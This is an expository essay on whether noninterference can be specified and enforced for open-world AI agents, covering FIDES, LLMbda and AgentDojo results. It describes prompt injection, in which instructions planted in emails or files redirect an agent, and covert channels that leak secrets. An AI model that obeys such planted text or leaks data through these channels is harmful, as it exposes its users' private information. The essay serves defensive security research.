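# Noninterference and open-world AI agents: what stands in the way and what might replace it

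## What noninterference requires and what it assumes

A computer program has the security property called noninterference when changes to its secret inputs never change what a restricted observer sees. Goguen and Meseguer introduced the property for systems that many people share in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). They say one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with certain commands affects what the second group can see. Rushby credited the idea with giving military multilevel security a formal basis in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992), and engineers have since proved versions of it for working software. *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*, by Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues, surveys operating-system kernels, a browser kernel and a file system that come with such proofs.

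Noninterference makes up for a weakness in access control, which settles who may open a file but not where its contents go afterwards. Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives the example of a tax program on a home computer. The program needs the owner's financial records to fill in the return, and it also sends billing details to its vendor. Without access to the records the program would be useless, but once it has access, the owner cannot tell whether the billing message contains some of them.

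The same problem arises with AI agents, systems in which a language model picks the actions and ordinary software carries them out. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of a coding agent that needs a secret key to upload finished software to a server. The agent's owner wants the key to go only to that server. An agent that also writes letters, buys things and negotiates will pick up many more secrets, many of them other people's. Noninterference is a very strict way of specifying that the agent must keep them secret. Its inventors had much more orderly systems in mind, so it is an open question whether the property, or some relaxed version of it, can work for an agent acting in the open world.

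### Two runs of one program

Suppose that every piece of data in a program is either high or low. High data is secret, and low data is visible to the restricted observer. Now run the program twice. Both runs start with the same low data, while the high data may differ in any way at all. If the low data at the end also agrees, for every such pair of runs, the program satisfies noninterference. In Smith's notation μ and ν stand for two possible contents of memory at the start, μ′ and ν′ for the contents at the end, and $\sim_L$ for agreement on all low data. The condition is then

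$$\mu \sim_L \nu \;\Rightarrow\; \mu' \sim_L \nu'$$

provided that both runs finish. This version applies only to deterministic programs, which do the same thing whenever they start from the same data. An observer who sees the final low data can conclude nothing about the initial high data, since any other high data would have led to the same view. The program may still read, combine and overwrite secrets as much as it likes, so long as nothing low varies with them.

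Here is a program that fails, with `secret` high and `leak` low:

```
leak = secret;
```

If one run starts with `secret` set to 6 and the other with `secret` set to 7, they end with different values in `leak`. This is called an explicit flow because the program copies secret data into an output.

The next program follows an example in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977). It copies nothing secret. The value of `secret` is either 0 or 1.

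```
leak = 1;
if (secret == 0) leak = 0;
```

The program assigns only the constants 1 and 0 to `leak`, yet `leak` ends up equal to `secret`. This is an implicit flow, meaning that the program reveals data by which action it takes. When `secret` is 1, the program skips the last assignment, and the observer learns the secret because that assignment didn't happen. A monitor that follows a single run and raises an alarm only when the program writes to a low variable under a high condition misses the leak in that run. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, conclude more generally that confidentiality is a property of the set of all possible runs, not of any single run. A condition on sets of runs was later named a hyperproperty.

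Goguen and Meseguer instead take a sequence of commands, remove the ones that must not interfere, and require that the low users see the same outputs with or without them. Suppose that creating, writing and deleting a certain file must not interfere with some user, and that the file did not exist at the start. The system must then keep telling that user that there is no such file, whatever the others have done to it. This requirement hides the fact that somebody acted, whereas varying only the secret data, as in the two programs above, tests whether the content is hidden. Nelson and colleagues treat these as separate specifications and recommend choosing by what the system is supposed to hide. The difference matters for a shared calendar, where other people may well know that an appointment exists.

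### Labels and the join

Nobody can test a program on every pair of runs. In information-flow control, a programmer instead attaches labels to the data, carries them through the computation and checks them before anything goes out. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gave the labels their usual mathematical structure, a lattice. It has a finite set of security classes and a relation that lists which class may flow into which. Any two classes have a lowest class into which both may flow, called their join, and a highest class that may flow into both. With only two labels, low and high, low may flow into high but not the reverse, and their join is high.

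Denning's richer example is a system with medical, financial and criminal records, where each label is a set of record types. Information may flow into an object only if the object's label includes at least the same types. A letter that draws on somebody's medical and financial records gets the join of the two labels, {medical, financial}, and may flow only into objects whose labels include both types. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses labels that name the permitted readers. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read a text derived from both. The join here is the intersection of the two lists, so adding a source can shorten the list of readers but not lengthen it.

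Two rules use the labels to reject the two programs. When a program computes a value from several sources and stores it, the join of the sources' labels must be allowed to flow to the destination. This rule rejects the copying program. When a program branches on a condition, the condition's label must be allowed to flow to everything that any branch could write. This rejects the branching program because its condition is high and `leak` is low. Smith builds both rules into a type system for a small programming language and proves that every program that type-checks satisfies the two-run condition.

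A program can violate the label rules without leaking anything. Denning and Denning consider a program that assigns a secret to a public variable only if x is 0 and, inside that branch, x is also not 0. The assignment never runs, so nothing leaks, but the label check still rejects the program. They accept this imprecision because an exact test is impossible, since it would also solve the halting problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

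Noninterference can also protect integrity, with labels that mark how far data deserves trust. Trusted data may flow into untrusted places, but untrusted data may not flow into trusted ones. The two-run condition then requires everything trusted to come out the same when the untrusted inputs change. Anything computed from both a trusted and an untrusted source is untrusted. The terms can be confusing because trusted data, also called "high-integrity" data, takes the place in the lattice that low data has for confidentiality. *SPA* (2026) applies both confidentiality and integrity to agents. Sensitive data should not reach destinations that lack authorization for it, and data of doubtful origin should not influence actions that require more trustworthy data. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that the symmetry between the two is incomplete, because a program can also ruin good data by computing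 the wrong answer, which no rule about flows from outsiders will prevent.

### What the definition takes as given

Each version of the definition starts from a description of the system, so a proof applies to the real system only as far as that description is accurate. The description must fix the interface, the security levels and the observer, and it must treat the system as closed.

The interface is the complete list of a system's inputs and outputs. Goguen and Meseguer begin with a set of users, a set of states, a set of commands and a set of outputs. Two functions determine how each command changes the state and what each user sees in it. Rushby's machine has much the same parts. The sets can be infinite, and users' permissions can change while the system runs. But noninterference is a claim about all sequences of commands from the list, so an existing proof does not cover a command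 added later.

Levels can be more or less rigid. Denning and Denning assume that each variable's class is declared in the program and never changes. In Denning's earlier model, an object's class may also vary with its contents, and Nelson and colleagues describe kernels where the level of an action depends on which process is running. Even in these flexible cases, someone has decided in advance what the levels are, which flows they allow and what rule assigns each item its level.

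Sabelfeld and Myers write that a system protects confidential information only relative to a model of what attackers and users can observe. Their example is a smart card, which must draw its power from a terminal that its owner may not trust. A program that leaks nothing on an abstract computer can leak on the card, because the terminal can measure the current it draws. Nelson and colleagues formalize observation as a function that returns what each party sees in each state of the system.

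In a closed system, information travels only by the routes in the system's description. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function contains everything the system gives its users. They say that users presumably also learn things outside the system, which they do not try to describe. They also set aside inference, where someone works out a forbidden fact from permitted ones. Timing, nontermination and the combination of separately secure programs can each cause a leak that the simple two-run condition misses.

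### The loop of an AI agent

An agent built on a language model has four parts: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. The harness is ordinary software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and can enforce rules on them. Costa and colleagues describe how the parts work together. The harness sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model returns text, which is either a final answer or a request to run a tool with particular arguments. The model cannot run anything itself. If the harness accepts the request, it runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating this process until the model returns a final answer.

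In their formal model, the environment is a store of data, and a tool is a function that takes the current store and some arguments and returns an updated store and some text. Their examples come from an office assistant with tools for reading emails, sending messages and setting calendar events. Everything the harness puts into the conversation counts as input. The outputs are the final answer and any effect of a tool call that an outsider can notice. Costa and colleagues note that even a web search may have such an effect, by showing up in a website's visitor statistics.

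Explicit and implicit flows both occur in agents. The flow is explicit if the agent pastes a secret into an email, and implicit if the secret affects whether the agent sends an email or to whom. Labels are harder to apply to agents because private data, unvetted tool results and channels to the outside all meet in one agent, as *APPA* (2026) describes. A cautious harness labels each model response with the join of the labels of everything in the conversation, because any of it may have influenced the response. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* calls finer-grained labeling an open challenge.

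An open-world agent is one that acts through tools in an environment whose contents, parties and channels nobody has listed in advance. Most tasks people want personal assistants to do require such an agent, including the modest one that follows.

### A calendar assistant

A hypothetical assistant manages Ines's calendar. When people write to propose meetings, it checks the calendar, replies with possible times and books the meeting. It is allowed to reveal when Ines is free, but not why she is busy.

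To state this as noninterference, a designer labels the hours of each calendar entry low and the title, place, guests and notes high. Incoming emails are low and untrusted, and the replies are the low output. In the simplest version, the designer stipulates all four assumptions: one mailbox is the only way in or out, the levels don't change, the correspondents see only the replies, and they have no other source of information about Ines.

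Two calendars have the same busy hours, but Tuesday at two is an oncology appointment in one and a haircut in the other. If the same email asks for that slot in both cases, the assistant's replies must be identical. If the assistant writes that Ines will be at the hospital, it leaks the information by copying it. It also fails the test if it offers to move the haircut but declines to move the oncology appointment, even if it doesn't say what either one is. The correspondent who gets the refusal learns that Ines has something on Tuesday that she will not move, so information has leaked through an implicit flow. A good human secretary would probably do the same thing, and most employers would be grateful.

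A designer who labels the busy hours low has already decided that other people may see them, even though they come from the same calendar entries as the reasons. The designer could equally label the whole calendar high and then permit the release of the hours, which is an instance of declassification. Either way, the hours may reveal a good deal, for instance if Ines is busy at two o'clock every third Tuesday for half a year.

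People want more from such an assistant than secrecy about one calendar. The broader aim is boundary respect, meaning that an agent neither extracts from nor intrudes on what belongs to another person without licence. The assistant would keep Ines's reasons to itself, and it would not pry into why her correspondents are busy or put events into their calendars unasked. A stranger could request an hour by email but could not get the assistant to cancel somebody else's appointment. If an entry reads "job interview, Tomas", then Tomas has an interest in who hears of it, whatever Ines thinks. The two-run condition applies to what leaves the assistant, and its integrity dual applies to what outsiders can cause through it. Neither covers whether the assistant should have asked a correspondent a nosy question, because the formal model treats the answer as just another input.

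## Why an open-world agent seems unable to satisfy it

The specification for Ines's assistant worked because its designer stipulated an interface, fixed levels, a known observer and a closed system. A sceptic can argue that an open-world agent has none of these, and that even with all four it would have to violate noninterference to be useful. The second argument is harder to answer because better engineering would not weaken it.

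### An agent with no given edge

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare two agents in *Embedded Agency*. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pixels. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no such function to give inputs to, because her choice is itself a fact about that world, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded. They say an embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels.

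Goguen and Meseguer's definition, which lists commands and outputs, fits Alexei. For an agent like Emmy, somebody has to decide which parts of the world count as internal. Suppose Ines's assistant keeps a file of notes on her correspondents' habits. The file is internal if nobody else can open it, an output if a backup service copies it, and an input if a colleague can edit it. All three could be true in the same week.

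Copies of the agent make the line harder to draw. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two robots with the same source code and the same experiences, and ask whether one should act as if its decisions controlled both. The answer depends on where that robot draws the boundary around itself. Their subject is rational choice, but the boundary matters for secrecy too. If a second copy of the assistant books Ines's travel from the same calendar, a proof about the first copy's mailbox does not cover what the second copy writes to a hotel.

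*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) raises a similar problem for AIXI, an idealized learner that is optimal across a very broad class of environments. The theory assumes that agent and environment interact only through set channels of actions and observations. An environment that contains another AIXI falls outside the class, so the guarantees no longer apply. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the more practical point that an agent inside its environment is vulnerable to spying and manipulation by that environment. Other parties may get information about the agent through routes that its designer did not consider outputs.

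A designer can still choose an interface for an embedded agent and state a property over it, which weakens this argument. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) models an agent that its environment simulates step by step, which is about as embedded as an agent can be, and still describes the agent's capabilities by its input-output behavior. But the designer has to choose the interface, and a proof covers only the one chosen.

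### Levels that change with the task

Conventional security policies govern a fixed piece of code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of Android, where a developer picks permissions for a single-purpose app and the user approves them at installation. An agent has no single fixed purpose, so a person or program must infer from the wording of each user request what the agent may access.

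*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* illustrates the difficulty with a browser agent. A user tells the agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, saying that the job is done. Under a tight policy, the agent can only open that issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent now needs new permissions, but its conversation may already contain text from strangers, who should not be able to influence those permissions. Wiping the conversation is safe but loses what the agent has learned. The agent may also discover that issue 745 depends on another issue and decide to summarize both. A helpful assistant would do this anyway, but a planted instruction could equally cause it.

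Noninterference allows security levels to vary, but only by a rule fixed in advance. For an open-world agent, that rule would have to assign levels to documents and people for each request before anyone knows what the requests will be or which documents and people they will involve.

Randomness causes a separate difficulty. A language model can return different text for the same prompt, so two runs may differ even when the assistant leaks nothing, and it would then fail the simple two-run condition. The natural repair is to compare the probabilities of outputs instead of the outputs themselves. But Ryan and Schneider report in *Process Algebra and Non-interference* that systems that can behave in more than one way had already led to a proliferation of refined definitions, while the precise meaning of confidentiality remained controversial.

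### The secret in the bill

Even if the designer draws a line and lists every output that crosses it, an output on the list can still carry a secret. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to stop the program from passing the data to its owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough, because the owner must get a copy of the bill, and the program can encode data in the amount. If the customer would accept any charge from $40.00 to $40.99, the cents can encode which of a hundred diagnoses a patient has. Lampson estimates that restricting the form of the bill would reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but writes that cutting it to zero "requires more far-reaching measures".

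The bill is a legitimate channel, but Lampson also describes covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information. A service can vary how heavily it uses the machine, and another program can detect the change in performance. With suitable coding, any nonzero effect, however small, can carry a message reliably. Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would ensure confinement, but Lampson dismisses this rule as "quite impractical". Without total isolation, somebody has to list the channels and block each one, and he doubts that a rigorous way of finding them all exists for any system of even moderate complexity.

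In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls first encountering the problem at a meeting about an experimental security kernel. He had just proved that the kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, a standard set of access rules for classified data. Its designer then explained how a high-level process could signal to a lower-level one by using up the disk quota. Noninterference is stricter than those access rules and would have exposed this channel, but only if the kernel's formal description had included how an exhausted quota affects what the lower-level process sees.

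Lampson was more hopeful than the sceptics who draw on him, and proposed masking, where the customer determines everything that goes into a channel. For example, the customer computes the bill from the service's published specifications, and the service can only accept or refuse the job, as a supplier does with a purchase order. This works because both sides know the terms that determine the correct amount.

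It is much less clear how a customer could mask an agent. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) considers a customer who cannot compute the bill and can only check that it looks plausible. Ines is in roughly this position with every letter her assistant writes. If she could work out each one in advance, she would hardly need the assistant. Schroeder de Witt adds that learned agents generally have no complete specification to check their behavior against. He also holds that reducing a channel's capacity cannot eliminate leakage while the system remains useful. He worries separately that an agent could choose the most damaging thing to leak.

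### Useful actions depend on private facts

The definitions in Costa and colleagues allow a more exact version of the claim about usefulness. They call a task data independent if a single sequence of tool calls, with a single final response, solves it whatever the agent's data store contains. Write $D$ for the set of possible stores and $S(d)$ for the set of action sequences that solve the task when the store is $d$. The task is data independent when

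$$\bigcap_{d \in D} S(d) \neq \varnothing$$

and data dependent otherwise. A user who asks an agent to complete today's tasks from a to-do app has set a data-dependent task, since the agent cannot know which tools to call until it has read the list.

In a data-dependent task, no single sequence of actions works for every possible store, so an agent that always succeeds must act differently for at least two of them. If the stores differ only in their high data and the restricted observer can see the difference in the agent's actions, the agent violates noninterference. Even a perfect agent would violate it by doing the task correctly, because the argument doesn't depend on attackers, bugs or the weaknesses of language models.

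If the assistant reads the calendar and warns only Ines about a clash, noninterference still holds, because nobody else sees its behavior vary with the secret data. The conflict arises when the agent deals with other people, by writing to them, booking with them or buying from them.

Costa and colleagues considered noninterference for FIDES, their agent design based on information-flow control, but rejected it as "too restrictive". They write that enforcing it would essentially mean disallowing any tool call that may write low data after any call that may read high data. With the whole calendar labeled high, Ines's assistant could not answer the email after opening the calendar.

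That statement is partly about enforcement, not just the property. Suppose the assistant reads the calendar and then sends every correspondent the same message, that Ines will reply soon. This satisfies noninterference, but the rule would block it, because a monitor that follows only one run cannot determine whether a different calendar would have produced the same message. A better enforcement method could allow such messages, but it would still have to block the replies people want, because those depend on the calendar.

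### Buying a medicine

A hypothetical shopping agent buys medicines for its users, and an onlooker, perhaps a payment company, sees the orders. One user in a hundred has a certain condition. In a given month, the agent orders a particular medicine for 60% of the users who have the condition. It also orders the medicine for the 1% of users without the condition who take it for some other reason.

Out of 10,000 users, 100 have the condition, and the agent places orders for 60 of them. It also places orders for 99 of the 9,900 others. An onlooker who sees one order and knows these rates should therefore believe that the user has the condition with probability

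$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.01}{0.60 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.99} = \frac{60}{159} \approx 0.38.$$

A single purchase raises the onlooker's belief from 1% to about 38%, even though the agent copied no medical record and wrote nothing about its user's health. A month with no order is also informative, though much less so. It lowers the onlooker's belief from 1% to about 0.4%.

To satisfy noninterference, the agent would have to order the medicine with the same probability whether or not the user has the condition. It could order for nobody, which makes it useless. It could order for everybody, which means buying the medicine for 9,900 people without the condition to hide the 100 who have it. With any probability in between, it would leave some patients without the medicine and send it to some people who don't need it.

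The agent cannot hide the order from everyone, because the pharmacy has to know which medicine to send. A plain box may hide the contents from the courier, and some payment methods reveal less than others. The designer can sensibly make the pharmacy a permitted reader of the order, which removes the violation by changing the policy. An open-world agent would need a similar decision for every seller it comes across.

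The figure of 38% assumes that the onlooker knows the rates. Somebody who doesn't know what the medicine treats may learn nothing from the order. The agent still fails noninterference, because the order varies with the condition whether or not anyone can interpret it. This strictness is a strength, since a designer seldom knows what outsiders know, but it is also why the property rules out the purchase entirely. By the same standard, a patient who asks for the medicine at a pharmacy counter leaks information to everybody in the queue.

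### A complaint older than AI agents

Security researchers were debating the usefulness of noninterference long before language models existed. *Non-Interference: Who Needs It?* (Ryan, McLean and colleagues, 2001) was a panel at a computer security workshop in Nova Scotia. According to Price (2001), in *14th Computer Security Foundations Workshop CSFW 2001*, it was the most eagerly anticipated session of the meeting, and the topic seemed ideal for a hostile discussion. But no such discussion followed, and nobody took up Paul Syverson's attempt to object from the floor. John McLean held that researchers had to understand fundamental principles such as noninterference before they could fully analyze secure systems, a view Price thought summed up the panel. The panel is evidence that doubts about noninterference were familiar by 2001, but not that the field shared them.

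Millen, who sat on that panel, was more critical in a later interview with Muehlhauser. He said that under definitions of noninterference, even a fraction of a bit about the protected party is too much, while people really want to know whether somebody can set up a recurrent channel that yields a large or unbounded amount of information. By that standard, it might be tolerable to reveal one medicine order but not a monthly record of all a person's orders.

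Government systems for classified data ran into a related problem. Their basic mechanism lets data move only upwards in sensitivity, which Cryptosmith's *Observations on Multi-Level Security* calls impractical outside a few intelligence applications. Cryptosmith also says that there are no working examples of a high-performance system without covert channels, though nobody has conclusively proved that one is impossible.

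### How far the argument reaches

The argument from usefulness proves that if a task requires an agent's visible actions to vary with data labeled high, no agent can both do the task reliably and satisfy noninterference for that data. Requiring noninterference for all private data is therefore too strict for most errands that people would give an open-world agent.

A weaker version of the property may still work. The medicine order has to depend on the user's condition, but it need not depend on her bank balance, her address book or the diagnosis of the agent's previous customer. A designer could require that two runs which differ only in those facts produce the same order. Researchers were relaxing the definition in similar ways before anyone had such agents in mind. Mullins, for instance, generalized Rushby's conditional noninterference into admissible interference, which handles conditional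 information flow in nondeterministic systems.

The arguments from embeddedness and confinement show that a list of outputs may be incomplete, not that noninterference is too strict. An incomplete list makes a proof of noninterference, or of any weaker property over the same outputs, less informative about the real system. Relaxing noninterference could let the agent buy the medicine, but it would not close a channel like Millen's disk quota.

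## Proving noninterference of the software around the model

Nobody can prove much yet about what a language model will do with a prompt, but the harness around it is ordinary software, and people have proved things about ordinary software for decades. Proofs about the harness may therefore answer part of the sceptic's case. Such a proof can treat the model as a black box that turns a conversation into text. If the harness never puts secret data into a conversation, the model's output cannot depend on secret data, however badly the model behaves. This holds even if the model's output is random, because the same conversation gives the same probabilities. A proof about the harness then also covers the agent, provided that the model sees only what the harness sends it and remembers nothing between calls.

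Two designs use this idea. FIDES tracks labels through an agent's loop and checks them before each tool call. LLMbda is a small programming language for writing agents, with a noninterference theorem that covers every program written in it. Both are mainly meant to stop prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in an email or a web page for an agent to read and obey. This is a failure of integrity, because untrusted data changes a trusted action.

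### How FIDES handles a request

Costa and colleagues work through a task like summarizing the top three emails in a user's mailbox and sending the summary to a coworker. The conversation starts with the user's request, which FIDES normally labels trusted and public. The model requests a call to the email tool, and the result comes back with a separate label on each field, so a sender's address can be trusted while the body of the message is untrusted.

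A basic planner, the part of the harness that chooses the next step, puts the whole result into the conversation. Since the conversation's label is the join of all the labels in it, one untrusted email makes every later tool call untrusted. If only trusted calls may send messages, the harness blocks the summary.

FIDES avoids this by hiding data from the main model. When a field would raise the conversation's label, the planner stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool without seeing the contents, and the harness fills in the value just before the call. To write the summary, FIDES uses a quarantined model, a separate language model with no tools. It reads the emails and returns a summary, which the harness stores in a new variable that carries the emails' labels. The main model then requests a tool call to send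 that variable to the colleague.

The harness checks the labels before it runs the call. One rule requires that untrusted data did not influence the call. Another requires that everyone who can read the destination channel is also allowed to read what the agent is sending. A policy can apply the trust rule to the choice of tool and the recipient but not to the text of the message. An instruction planted in an email could still ruin the summary, for instance by blanking it, but could not change who receives it.

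Sometimes the main model needs information from the hidden data. For example, the user may want a calendar event only if one of the emails requests a meeting. The quarantined model can check the emails and return yes or no, and the planner can reveal that answer to the main model. A policy may let the agent act on the answer because a single bit gives an attacker little influence.

### Strict for integrity, looser for confidentiality

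The trust rule covers both the decision to call a tool and the call's arguments, so each call that passes the full rule comes from a conversation that contains only trusted data. If two runs differ only in untrusted data, the model receives the same conversation in both and requests the same call with the same probability. This is noninterference for integrity, as long as no policy makes an exception for yes-or-no answers. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) credit FIDES with a noninterference theorem for one specific agent loop, whichever tools the loop uses.

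The confidentiality rule checks only the arguments. Suppose Ines's assistant has stored a link from a stranger's email in a variable labeled public. It then reads her private calendar and opens the link only if Tuesday's appointment is medical. The link is not secret, so the check passes, but the website's owner can infer from the visit that the appointment is medical.

Costa and colleagues accept leaks like this one and prove a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which forbids explicit flows and tolerates implicit ones. Take a run that starts from a data store $d_1$, and let $g$ be the combined effect of its tool calls on a store. Explicit secrecy requires, for every other store $d_2$,

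$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

where $=_L$ means agreement on all low data. The definition replays the same calls on different secrets. It doesn't ask which calls the agent would have made if the secrets had been different. In the example, the recorded calls open the link whatever the calendar contains, so explicit secrecy holds. Noninterference compares two real runs. With a haircut on Tuesday the assistant would not have opened the link, so it fails.

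Costa and colleagues avoided full noninterference because of the calls it would block, but their strict integrity rule also blocks useful calls. Many banking tasks in their tests ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the rule blocks most of the actions those instructions require. They count these failures as intended because they want to prevent the agent from obeying text from an untrusted source.

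### An inbox with three readers

Labels can also prevent leaks when there is no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, published in June 2026, describes a user, Alex, who asks an agent to deal with his unanswered emails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco has written too, and is curious about the numbers, but he may not see them yet. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. Once the agent has read both, the harness gives its reply the label

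$$\{\text{Alex}, \text{Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}$$

and the agent cannot send the reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out.

The label depends on what the agent has read, not on what the reply contains, so a reply that only thanked Marco for his message would get the same label. The agent could not answer Priya either, because she is not allowed to read Marco's email. It would have to ask Alex about both replies or handle each email in a separate conversation.

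### Conversations inside a programming language

LLMbda lets a programmer create such separate conversations as needed. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language that builds programs out of functions, with operations on a conversation with a model. A program can send a prompt, receive a response and run the response as code. The command `fork` runs part of the program on a copy of the conversation and then discards the copy, and `clear` empties the conversation. An LLMbda program quarantines a model by clearing a forked copy, which produces a fresh conversation whose contents never enter the main one. In the inbox example, a program could fork and clear before each email, so that neither reply would get the other email's label.

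Every value in LLMbda has a label, and so does the conversation. When a program runs a response, every result gets at least the label of the conversation that produced the response. This applies even to code that the model has just written, so an attacker who controls a response cannot generate code whose results have a lower label than the conversation.

LLMbda also handles implicit flows in which a program leaks a secret by not doing something. Garby and colleagues found this leak in CaMeL, an earlier agent design in which a model writes a program for the task before it sees any untrusted data. CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs, so a variable stays labeled public when the program skips an assignment to it.

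In the example for LLMbda, a program first tells the model to remember that x is false. It then tells the model to set x to true, but only if a secret is true. Finally, it asks for x. LLMbda stops the program as soon as it tries to send the second message, because a secret condition would change a public conversation. Raising the conversation's label at that point would not be enough, because when the secret is false, the program never sends the message, so the conversation would stay public and the answer would reveal the secret.

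### Noninterference when runs are random or never finish

A guarantee for LLMbda has to allow for random responses and for programs that never finish, either because they loop forever or because a label check stops them. Garby and colleagues prove termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference (TIPNI). Under TIPNI, if two starting points look the same to an observer, each visible result must be equally likely from both, except for differences that unfinished runs could account for.

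For one starting point, let μ(q) be the probability that the program finishes with a result that looks like q to the observer. Let ν(q) be the same for the other starting point. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than one, and the missing part is the probability of not finishing. The two are compatible, written $\mu \smile \nu$, if some third set ω is at least as large as both for every result and still adds up to at most one:

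$$\mu \smile \nu \;\iff\; \exists\, \omega:\; \mu \le \omega,\;\; \nu \le \omega,\;\; \sum_q \omega(q) \le 1$$

Suppose that with one private calendar, an assistant answers "yes" with probability 0.5 and "no" with probability 0.3, and otherwise never finishes. With another calendar, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.5. The two pairs are compatible because ω can be 0.5 for each answer, which adds up to exactly one. If the second pair were 0.4 and 0.6, ω would have to add up to at least 1.1, exceeding the limit of one. Unfinished runs could not explain that difference, so the calendar must have affected the answers themselves.

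In slightly simplified notation, let $C$ be a conversation, $e$ a program, and $\sim_m$ the relation of looking the same to an observer at level $m$. Let $[\![C, e]\!]_m$ be the probabilities of the results as that observer sees them. TIPNI is then

$$C_0 \sim_m C_1 \;\wedge\; e_0 \sim_m e_1 \;\Rightarrow\; [\![C_0, e_0]\!]_m \smile [\![C_1, e_1]\!]_m$$

If both programs always finish, the probabilities must be equal. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them (half the sum of the absolute differences) is at most the programs' average probability of not finishing. In the compatible example, the distance and the average are both 0.15.

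To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running programs. It skips any part of a computation whose label rises above what the observer may see, and puts a dummy value in its place. Because the hidden parts never run, both starting points give the same probabilities. Each visible result is also at least as likely as in an ordinary run, since a hidden part can no longer prevent the program from finishing. These probabilities therefore serve as ω. The theorem holds for every LLMbda program, including agents that write and run new code, and needs no assumption about how the model generates its responses.

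The allowance for unfinished runs matters in practice because a failed label check counts as an unfinished run. TIPNI therefore permits Ines's assistant to go silent over some appointments and not others, even though a correspondent may notice.

### Endorsement and the Lean proof

Some tasks require untrusted data to affect a trusted action. LLMbda's `endorse` command relabels such data as trusted. In one example, a quarantined model sorts an incoming email into one of a few fixed categories, and the program endorses the category and uses it as the subject line of the reply. Whoever wrote the email can influence which category appears but cannot write the subject line. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement weakens only integrity, so the guarantee for secrets holds whatever the program endorses. A reviewer can search an LLMbda program for `endorse`, and Garby and colleagues argue that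 explicit endorsement is easier to audit than the exceptions in FIDES, where a reviewer may not be able to tell an intended exception from a leak.

Garby and colleagues used Lean, a language in which a computer checks the proofs, to write the definitions, the theorems and the interpreter that runs LLMbda programs. The interpreter is also the harness that calls the model. To their knowledge, it is the first agent harness with machine-checked security theorems about the code that actually runs. This closes a common gap in such work, where the proof covers a simplified mathematical model rather than the software people use.

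Several things remain outside the proof. The interpreter matches the mathematical definition only if the model's responses follow fixed probabilities that depend on nothing but the conversation. The code that contacts the model over the network is unverified, and the proof treats it as a fixed function. Garby and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that their formal model places all data sources inside the program, whereas a real bank or calendar server would be outside it. A developer must also label the sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.

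Within these limits, the theorem shows that noninterference can be proved even though the model is random and poorly understood. It does not address the argument from usefulness, because the harness maintains noninterference by blocking the calls that would violate it.

### Results on AgentDojo

How much useful work is left after all this blocking is an empirical question. Both teams used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. Attackers plant instructions in the data that the agent reads. Costa and colleagues ran FIDES and a basic planner with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and without attacks the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

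| Setting | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner when both have checks (about 50% versus 42%, averaged over the four settings). With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that uses the variables more reliably, the advantage grows to 16 points. However, the basic planner without checks completes about 84% with GPT-4o, so the checks still substantially reduce task completion, even with FIDES's improvements.

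Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either, after Costa and colleagues excluded cases they thought the benchmark had misjudged. But they had labeled a field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the result shows what the checks do when the labels are right, not how often a designer would get them right.

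Garby and colleagues ran each of the 16 banking tasks three times with newer models. Their agent, Randori, is an LLMbda program that has the model write code for the task, practises on an artificial account until the code works, and only then runs it for real. Without attacks, it completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2, 36 with Qwen3.7-plus and 31 with MiMo-v2.5. They tested CaMeL with only GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. It completed 18 of 48 runs with each model when its policy checks were on, and 32 and 34 respectively when they were off.

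Randori resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. In both failures, which occurred with GPT-5.2, the user had told the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The code Randori generates may endorse untrusted data, and once it has endorsed the file, the label checks offer no protection. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, Randori resisted every attack with Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5, but it completed only 30 and 26, respectively, of the 48 attack-free runs.

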